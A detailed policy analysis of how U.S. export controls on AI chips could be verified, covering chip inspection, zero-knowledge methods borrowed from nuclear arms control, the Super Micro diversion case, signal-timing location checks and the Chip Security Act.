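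Mapping an entire AI chip would be an enormous job. Harack and colleagues say leading chips have tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and that it is unclear whether anyone could map a whole one. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by using a separate chip for each layer. At $50,000 per chip, a design with 100 layers would use up $5 million worth of chips, not counting microscopes and staff. It would be cheaper to scan only the parts that matter, such as the security module that holds the keys.

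Harack and colleagues know of no way to image an AI chip without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. A laboratory therefore can't use the chips it has imaged, and it can't be sure that the others are the same. An exporter could submit dozens of unaltered chips for examination and ship altered ones.

Destructive sampling is better suited to checking BIS's speed limit than to finding sabotage. A secret increase in speed would matter only if the exporter altered a large share of the shipment, and a random sample would then probably include some of the altered chips. But if a single altered chip could let a spy into a data centre, examining a sample is not enough.

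Hidden functions are also harder to find because a chip might contain a circuit that does nothing until it receives a particular signal. Ordinary tests wouldn't trigger it, since the inspector doesn't know the signal. Baker and colleagues point out that the inspector would have to confirm both that the chip matches its declared design and that the design contains no such circuit. Chinese officials have this worry about American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

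The laboratory can compare a scan with the declared design only if it has the design, which chipmakers will be reluctant to provide. Harack and colleagues expect companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and their governments, to intensely resist any inspection that might reveal how the companies make their most advanced chips. An inspector working under the WTO's rules would have little power to demand the design.

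### How arms controllers check a secret object

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle warheads must convince foreign inspectors that it is destroying real ones without showing them how to build one. The inspectors can measure a warhead's radiation or fire neutrons through it, but the raw results would reveal its design.

The traditional answer is an information barrier, a machine that takes the measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. This works only if both sides trust the machine. The host country must be sure that it doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't installed a hidden switch to turn the light green. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that after almost thirty years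 of research nobody had built a system that satisfied both sides.

The machine can check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the host then knows exactly what a fake needs to pass. It can instead compare the object with a template, a reference warhead that the inspectors already believe is real. They might get one by choosing a missile at random from those on active duty and taking its warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) stresses that the comparison depends on the template being authentic.

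In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to make the comparison without recording the secret. Their paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In one illustration, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she was honest. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals.

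Suppose each bag holds 40 marbles and each of the last two buckets already held 730. Bob counts 770 in both, so he knows the bags held the same number. He doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets, so he learns almost nothing about how many were in each bag. If Alice had rigged one pair of buckets to hide a difference between the bags, there was a one in ten chance that Bob would have left her that pair. They can repeat the procedure until Bob is satisfied.

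Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version for warheads that replaces the marbles with neutrons, which form bubbles in detectors. Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would collect 1,200 bubbles, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to form 700. The host secretly preloads that detector with 500. If the object is genuine, this detector and all the others show 1,200, apart from random variation, so the inspector sees a blank image. A fake that let through enough neutrons to form 900 would bring the total to 1,400 and stand out.

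The host could preload the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector decides at random which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. According to Glaser (2015), this gives the inspector 50% confidence of catching a cheating host after one round and 95% after five.

With ten objects, including the reference, the host's best strategy is to fake all nine of the others. If the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host escapes with a probability of:

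1/10 + 9/10 × 1/10 = 0.19

Philippe and colleagues tried the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. Using detectors, they confirmed a matching pattern and could distinguish altered ones. A host who cheats also risks revealing part of the secret, because a mismatch leaves a visible image.

### Which of these methods would work for chips?

The template is the most useful idea to borrow. BIS could obtain an H200 from a randomly chosen American customer, much as arms inspectors might pick a warhead from a deployed missile, so Nvidia could not have prepared the chip for the inspection. The laboratory would then compare each shipment bound for China with this reference chip.

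For each shipment, the laboratory would check only whether the chips match an ordinary H200. Specialists could determine once whether the H200's design stays below the limit, using Nvidia's documents and perhaps some dismantled chips. Matching is the weak point, because two chips can behave identically in every test and still differ in a fuse or a hidden circuit.

Random selection by the inspector also applies to AI chips. The exporter should have to commit to a shipment before learning which chips the laboratory will test and which programs it will run on them.

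Neutron images would be of little use for checking chips. In the 2012 simulation, detectors about an inch across revealed that 800 grams of plutonium were missing, but the difference between a legal and an illegal chip may be far too small to show up in such an image. A chip's physical structure is also less secret than a warhead's shape, since anyone who buys an H200 can X-ray it. Chipmakers instead protect information such as design files, firmware source code and signing keys.

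A digital information barrier might suit that kind of secret better. A computer could read Nvidia's confidential design files, calculate the chip's maximum speed and report only whether it is below the limit. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, a 2014 paper in *Nature*, suggested that the warhead method might inspire ways to compare other confidential data without revealing it. A laboratory would still have to confirm that the factory had built the chip described in the files.

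Both sides would also have to trust the computer. To address this problem in warhead inspections, Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, few enough that hobbyists have mapped them all, and nobody designing it in the 1970s would have rigged it for a future inspection. The device could detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two or three minutes.

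Kowitt and colleagues went further and used no digital processor. Their device counts neutrons with about 500 simple electrical parts, each large enough to X-ray or test separately, and it distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium. Only 15 parts carry the sensitive signal. But Kowitt and colleagues have not worked out how inspectors would certify the parts or check the rest of the equipment, including the detector and its power supply.

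A chip inspector can take some of the same precautions by using simple power meters and an independent clock, but the product itself is a modern processor. Kowitt and colleagues kept such chips out of their instrument because, they say, current techniques can't rule out undeclared circuits among millions of transistors. An H200 has about 80 billion transistors, and the inspector can't replace it with simpler hardware such as an Apple IIe.

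This degree of suspicion is probably unnecessary for the January rule, because BIS, Nvidia and the laboratory are all subject to American law, and a confidentiality agreement could protect Nvidia's files. Jointly trusted equipment would matter much more if China also had to accept the result, for example under a treaty limiting both countries' chips.

### How ready are the newer proposals?

Several reports in 2025 assessed technology for verifying international agreements on AI. They focused mostly on what chips compute, but some of the same tools could help establish what a chip is. The table summarizes their assessments of the most relevant tools.

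| Method | What exists | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Glitter and photographs | Cheap materials that need no change to the chip | Inspectors have to visit the chips |
| Attestation | A feature of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips | Keys may not be safe from a capable state, and the inspector must trust the manufacturer |
| Matching a scanned chip to its design | Industry methods for reverse-engineering chips | Cost, time and an unsolved matching problem |
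| Jointly built verification hardware | Mostly designs and early research | Rivals must agree on the design and oversee its manufacture |

Manufacturers could also build chips with limits that are easier to verify. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that encrypt their links to one another, so that the hardware could restrict how many work together. An inspector could then check a documented restriction instead of searching for an undocumented capability. But the restriction would have to survive physical attacks by the chip's owner, possibly with a government's help, and the paper lists that as an open problem.

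Experts disagree widely about how long such hardware would take to develop. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for a system that rival states could use, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The research had attracted little money by then. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, a secure device that would monitor AI chips from outside.

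Some of these assessments may already be too pessimistic. Baker and colleagues described mathematical proof that firmware or a circuit does only what it should as slow and labour-intensive, but expected AI to reduce the work involved. AI systems have since become much better at writing computer-checked proofs. But such a proof would cover only the design the manufacturer handed over, so someone would also have to show that the chip in the crate matches it.

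People may provide evidence sooner than hardware can. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the methods closest to ready. If a manufacturer had hidden extra speed in a mass-produced chip, benchmarks would not reveal it, but some of the company's engineers would probably know, and one of them could tell BIS. How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues add that when the stakes are high, the party under inspection can keep its knowledgeable staff away from the inspectors.

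## Can an inspection before export show where chips end up?

An inspection before export cannot show where chips end up, because smugglers usually divert them after the inspector has left. At the airport or warehouse, an inspector can only check the declared buyer and route, and whether the licence allows them. These checks can stop careless smugglers and expose some front companies. Finding out whether the buyer kept the chips requires another check after delivery.

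### Following the paperwork

Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of exported chips through their documents. The licence, the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement about who will use the chips should all list the same parties, quantities and destination. The checker then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill (the document that travels with air freight) and the receiving warehouse's log.

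Suppose BIS has licensed fifty servers for a cloud company in Abu Dhabi, but the air waybill lists a freight company in Hong Kong as the consignee. That is a good reason to hold the shipment. If the waybill is correct but the warehouse in Abu Dhabi logs only forty servers, someone should ask about the other ten.

These checks are cheap because language models can do much of the reading and nobody has to enter the buyer's premises. But Avellar and Grunewald rate their effectiveness as low, since a smuggler with moderate resources can forge documents. They think the checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. Once a foreign reseller owns the chips, a checker needs the reseller's records and may need help from the reseller's government to get them.

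Forgery is easier with help from inside the supply chain. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal exports of AI servers to China. They included a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica. If the same people forge the invoice and the end-user statement, the two will agree. Records from a carrier with no stake in the sale are better evidence.

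### Checking the buyer

Exporters already collect basic information about their customers, such as their addresses, dates of incorporation and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also identify the customer's parent companies, ultimate owners, directors and data centres. Exporters would screen these names against American blacklists, probably using a commercial service that searches corporate filings for hidden links.

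In *Covert Compute*, a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used public Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Kondi also mapped the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer. However, the importer was already under American scrutiny, and a company's owners are easier to trace when there is a reason to suspect it. An exporter has to spot a suspicious buyer among many ordinary customers before the sale.

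Another check is whether the customer plausibly needs the chips. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Drug companies use AI, but an order that large should prompt questions about where the company will run the chips and what for.

Buyer checks work best against new companies with no data centre and little money of their own, and less well against front companies that have a real business or whose owners don't appear in the available records. Avellar and Grunewald rate these ownership checks as moderately effective, but the ratings they give all the methods are judgements, not test results. Even a thorough check describes the customer only at the time of sale.

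### The Super Micro case

A criminal case over Super Micro servers shows how genuine goods can reach the named buyer and still be diverted. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the indictment, which prosecutors unsealed in March 2026. The indictment charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

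According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and then delivered them to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly used false documents to persuade Super Micro that the buyer was the end user.

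The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At $400,000 each, that would be 6,250 servers. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, after the real servers had left. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the servers. Later they prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and warehouse security cameras recorded the preparations. Prosecutors describe this second staging as an attempt, so it may not have fooled the inspectors.

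Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the four counts include conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the company's board. His trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027, but Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) is the only source for the new date. Chang has not appeared in court.

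Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. On 8 December, International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had added allegations about Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider, to the case. Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but no court has yet tested the allegations against Liaw and Chang.

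### What the case means for inspectors

If the allegations are true, an inspector in the United States or Taiwan would have found real servers on their way to the company that had ordered them. The false claim was that this company would use them. The inspector might have doubted that claim after looking into the buyer's business, but could not have disproved it by examining the shipment.

The replicas could fool only someone who counted boxes and read labels. Inspectors therefore need to switch on a few randomly chosen machines and check what is inside using attestation, in which the chips give signed proof of their identity.

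Thousands of servers still boxed in a warehouse months after purchase should also have raised questions, because a company that pays $400,000 for a server normally wants to run it. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a delay in building a data centre, but an inspector can ask to see the building site and the electricity contract.

Super Micro's compliance staff carried out an audit while one of the company's founders was allegedly working against them. An insider can warn a buyer about an audit or influence what the auditors see, which is a reason to have an outside inspector repeat some of the seller's checks at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend getting the names of the buyer's representatives in advance and checking their identities on arrival.

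An inspection before export would still have been useful for recording every chip's serial number and public key, because most of the checks after delivery need a reliable list of which chips should be there.

### Seals and trackers

Container seals are cheap and need no access to the buyer's building, but they protect the goods only until delivery. In the Super Micro case, the alleged diversion began after delivery, so the seals could have arrived intact.

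A tracker can follow a shipment after it leaves the exporter. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in shipments of advanced chips they considered likely to reach China illegally. Officials need access to the shipment only before it leaves, and a tracker costs far less than a server.

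A tracker shows only its own location, which may not be where the chips are. A tracker in the packaging would stay behind if someone repacked the servers, as the logistics company allegedly did in the Super Micro case. A tracker inside a server would last longer, but its battery would eventually run out, and the walls of a data centre can block its signal. Secret trackers are therefore more useful for investigating suspects than for routinely checking every shipment, especially since smugglers would know to look for them if officials used them everywhere.

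Companies have sometimes relied on people to track chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This tracking ends at delivery, and it is expensive, open to abuse and would be hard to do for millions of chips.

### Visiting the data centre

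The most direct check after delivery is a site visit. Before the visit, the buyer sends the inspector the export licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan showing which racks hold the chips. The inspector then picks a random sample of chips, checks them against the list and takes dated photographs.

BIS often lacks a good record to check a company's chips against. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it should have now. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require buyers to keep an inventory. Data centres in a special BIS programme for approved users must keep an inventory and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the requirement to others.

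Even a rough estimate of power use can help an inspector check a company's claim about where its chips are running. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so fifty servers need about half a megawatt, plus power for cooling. If a company claims to be running them in an ordinary office, the inspector can tell that something is wrong without checking serial numbers.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site visits as highly effective, but they would reserve them for high-risk exports because the visits take so much labour. Visits are also the most intrusive check. An inspector needs permission to enter the building and perhaps the host government's consent. A visit confirms only that the chips were there that day, so a buyer who knows the date of the next visit can sell the chips in between, or borrow some to show the inspector.

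According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because it relied too heavily on the sites that countries declare. The agency now also uses other information about a country's nuclear activities. Chip inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because they only have to notice that chips are missing from the declared data centre, not find the secret one in China.

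### Inspecting by video

Video saves the cost of travel and lets one inspector check data centres in several countries in a day. There are two main versions.

Fixed cameras can film the racks continuously. Each camera would have its own secret key to prove that the video came from it, and another camera would film it to detect tampering. Laser scanners could detect anyone who entered the area around the racks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used fixed cameras to monitor nuclear material, but its tamper-resistant models aren't for sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial camera with digital certificates, but could not confirm that it records its location and the time.

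In the other version, a data centre employee carries a camera and follows the inspector's instructions. The inspector might ask to see the outside of the building, then a particular rack, then the serial number of the third server from the top. The inspector can also make up a code on the spot and ask the employee to hold it up to the camera, which makes it harder to substitute an old recording.

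AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend making unexpected requests and using equipment that the inspector controls. They rate both versions as moderately effective. A good replica also looks real on camera, so staff would have to switch on a server and have its chips answer an attestation challenge. Even then, the inspector would need to know that the answer came from the server on the screen. Palmarozzo found that remote auditors recorded fewer violations, which is another reason to combine video with some visits.

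### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also choose a few serial numbers at random and tell the owner to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and return it. If a chip didn't arrive, BIS would investigate.

A small number of requests can reveal a large diversion. Suppose a company has secretly sold 10% of its chips and BIS asks for 30 at random. The chance that the company still has all 30 is about:

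0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

BIS would therefore have a 96% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. A company that had sold only 1% of its chips would have a 74% chance of avoiding detection.

Returning chips would be inconvenient, but data centres already replace some of them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which the owner replaced about 0.45% a year because they failed. BIS could lend the owner a spare while it checked the original. Someone would still have to shut down a server and remove an expensive module, so the owner might reasonably worry about damage.

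BIS would need a central register of chips and their owners, and secure storage and trained staff at its chosen embassies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The register would be hard to keep accurate for chips that change owners abroad, because foreign resellers and governments would have to cooperate.

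The short deadline is meant to ensure that the chip was already in the right country. A smuggler might still be able to fetch a chip from nearby in time, but doing so at short notice would cost money and might attract customs officers' attention. The smuggler might instead submit a different chip with a copied serial number, but staff could detect the substitute through attestation.

### Timing a signal

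A chip that is switched on and connected to a network can help show where it is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip an attestation challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. A chip replies in 8 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip can be no further away than:

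200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km

The chip could be in Malaysia, Singapore, parts of Indonesia or the far south of Thailand, but it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A round trip between the two would take a signal at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and more than 17 milliseconds even in a straight line at the speed of light in a vacuum.

The real distance is usually well below the maximum because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance, so the chip needs firmware that answers quickly.

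The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is. If the chip in Kuala Lumpur took 30 milliseconds to answer, its maximum distance would be 3,000 kilometres, far enough for it to be in Shenzhen. This would not prove that the chip was in China, since the network might be slow. But Mulligan notes that deliberate delays would tend to produce a suspiciously large range of possible locations, which BIS could investigate.

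If the checker assumed that every signal moved at the speed of ordinary internet traffic, a smuggler with a fast private line could make a distant chip look closer. Using the physical speed limit instead prevents this, but enlarges the area where the chip could be. This larger area matters most near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a Chinese location.

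*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found this method much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. According to Mulligan, satellite signals also often fail to get through data centre walls.

Like attestation in general, the method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device near the landmark could then answer in the chip's place. Extracting the key from inside the chip would take highly specialised tools, so an ordinary broker probably couldn't do it, but a government might. A government might also take control of a landmark and falsify its measurements.

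### What location checks would cost

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the cost of the necessary firmware at under $1 million. A network of 100 to 500 landmarks would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per landmark. The highest annual figure would buy 250 H100s at $50,000 each. Avellar and Grunewald give the same costs and credit them to the earlier IAPS proposal, so the figures probably come from a single estimate.

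The estimate leaves out the staff needed to investigate chips that don't respond. This could be a lot of work. CSIS points out that cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centres have no internet connection. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond either. A missing response is therefore weak evidence of diversion by itself. BIS would need rules for how long a chip can go without responding before its owner has to show it to an inspector.

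CSIS also argues that smugglers could hide a chip's location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes internet traffic through another place. This is a good objection to systems that guess a location from an internet address, but a weaker one to signal timing, because a detour adds delay and so cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur.

The concern about trust is harder to answer. Foreign customers may avoid American chips if they think the US government can track the chips, even if the system reveals only a rough location. CSIS compares the idea to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Timing a signal gives no access to the data on a chip, so the comparison goes too far technically, but customers might still be suspicious.

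### Which check is best?

In 2026, Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed five types of location check. They judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspection and signal timing met all four criteria.

The table compares this assessment with Avellar and Grunewald's ratings.

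| Check | Access needed | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | Entry to the building | High | Meets all four criteria |
| Video inspection | Cameras or help from staff | Medium | Not secure enough |
| Returning chips | Removal of selected chips | High | Not secure enough |
| Signal timing | Network connection to the chip | High | Meets all four criteria |

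The two assessments differ on returning chips, which CSET calls mail-in inspection. CSET's doubts seem justified if embassy staff check only the serial number. Attestation would make the method much stronger, but staff would need suitable test equipment.

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. In every scenario, signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. This result probably doesn't depend on any one guess, but it could be wrong if all the scenarios shared a mistaken assumption, for example about how hard it is to steal a key.

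Feldgoise said signal timing has serious limitations and that inspectors should still visit sites, especially to follow up on warnings. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timing as a continuous first check, followed by video or a visit when something looks wrong. This seems sensible because timing can cover many chips at low cost, and a visitor can find out why a chip has stopped responding.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

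Nvidia has started to require some location checks itself. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the free software can verify the location and identity of a customer's chips. Nvidia says it already monitors more than 100,000 chips. It will also continue to visit customers after delivery.

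The requirement should make it riskier for a neocloud to resell its chips. It may have less effect on the small resellers that handle many chips before they reach a data centre, and it won't locate a stolen chip that never connects to Nvidia's system. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing technology to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. BIS and outside researchers would need to test how well this works when a customer tries to fake a chip's location.

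Nvidia could lose its export business if officials found that it had ignored smuggling, but it earns money from customers whom a stricter inspector might reject. Its checks would be more credible if BIS or an outside auditor could see the raw results.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). In his written testimony, he said that Fleet Intelligence would help but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

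Huang had also become more cautious about Megaspeed. Two days earlier, he had told House investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, the company did not divert chips to China. In his Senate statement, he said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that the new wording would still be true even if investigators found that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

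According to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. In a written statement, Huang denied giving her confidential information. Whatever the investigations find, a personal tie between a seller and a buyer is a good reason to have someone independent check the chips.

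### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to require checks after export. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

The bill was not yet law in early December. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators have considered adding to the annual defence act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Congress passes a defence act nearly every year, so this would greatly improve the bill's chances of becoming law.

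The committee's version would also allow "periodic on-site audits or inventories" instead of location technology, according to a definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. The Super Micro replicas suggest that this is a serious weakness, although Commerce could fix it in the detailed rules.

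The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that location checks are impossible, though checking the location of cooperative customers' chips is easier than catching a determined smuggler.

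Supporters have tried to reassure customers about surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the bill, says companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects privacy, but it means BIS would depend on companies to recognise and report problems.

### When the chip stays but the user is elsewhere

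All these checks can succeed without showing who is using the chips. Suppose the cloud company in Kuala Lumpur keeps every server it bought and rents them to an AI developer in Shenzhen. An inspector would find the right chips switched on in the right racks, and the chips would respond to the landmark in Singapore within 8 milliseconds. The developer's instructions arrive over a separate connection, and the extra delay from Shenzhen hardly matters when training a model takes weeks.

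BIS tried to close this gap with the rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November. According to Martin, the rule covers large data centres that serve Chinese companies and also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. A sales executive at an American server company told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia now faced more compliance requirements even though they had already passed background checks.

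Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling, and McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that it is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote use of American chips. If it sold remote use, some of the chips may have been at the locations listed in the export documents.

To enforce the rule, someone has to check the cloud company's customers and how much computing power each one uses. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors compare bills with the computer's own usage records. The total is the chip's maximum speed multiplied by the share of that speed it actually reached, the number of seconds it ran and the number of chips. For 400 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed for 30 days, that is:

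989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 400 ≈ 4.1 × 10²³ operations

If the bills to known customers account for only 3 × 10²³ operations, the auditor should ask who used the rest. These 400 chips have a combined TPP of about 6.3 million, roughly half the rule's threshold of 12 million. A Chinese developer might therefore also try to stay below the threshold by renting chips from several companies.

An auditor at one cloud company would see only part of that developer's total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud companies share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. The companies would also have to recognise when customers with different names had the same owner, so shell companies would again be a problem.

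## Who would hire the inspectors, and what would inspection cost?

The importing government, the exporting government, the exporter or the buyer could hire the inspectors. The most promising arrangement is probably for the buyer to pay and BIS to choose the inspector. Regular visits to data centres would cost little compared with the chips. For a $50,000 chip, the cost might be $2.50 a year if most chips are at large sites, or about $35 if most are at small ones.

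### Four possible clients

| Client | What it wants certified | Access it can grant | How it might bend the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing government | Local companies follow the rules it has accepted | Any site in the country, and customs records | Bury findings that would scare off investors |
| Exporting government | Configuration and destination | Goods on its own territory | Go easy on sales it favours |
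| Exporter | It has met its legal duties | Its sales records, and sites where its contracts allow visits | Avoid hard questions to good customers |
| Buyer | It can be trusted with more chips | Its own buildings and machines | Pick a lenient inspector or stage the visit |

Exporters already do some checking. In May 2025 BIS advised them to get written attestations about a data centre's infrastructure and to visit the site, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade journal. But an exporter that finds a problem may lose a customer, so it has a reason not to look closely. In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee criticised semiconductor companies for auditing their distributors too little. An audit official at one company had told the subcommittee that these audits were "not difficult" and "scripted".

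The subcommittee wanted chipmakers to audit every distributor every year. Carlson and Huneke object in *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* that a few bad actors probably handle most diversion, so easy audits of everyone would achieve little. Carlson and Huneke would concentrate audits on the riskiest companies. That makes sense for most visits, but the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly passed as a genuine large customer, so inspectors should also visit some companies at random.

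BIS has no customers to lose, but the US government may want a sale to go ahead. Under the 25% tariff, it collects $12,500 on each $50,000 chip that passes through the United States on its way to China. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports that, according to a House committee, Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military, with the Commerce Department's approval. An inspector looking for diversion would have found none if the chips stayed with those companies.

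The buyer can offer inspectors the best access, because it controls the building and can switch on the machines. An honest cloud company may gladly pay for a certificate that gets it chips sooner, but a front company would want the same certificate and would look for a lenient inspector.

### An importing country that wants to keep its chips

Malaysia has a lot to lose if the United States stops trusting it with AI chips. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers said in mid-November that about half the financing deals for new data centres had stalled. The government was then investigating smuggling and expecting new American controls.

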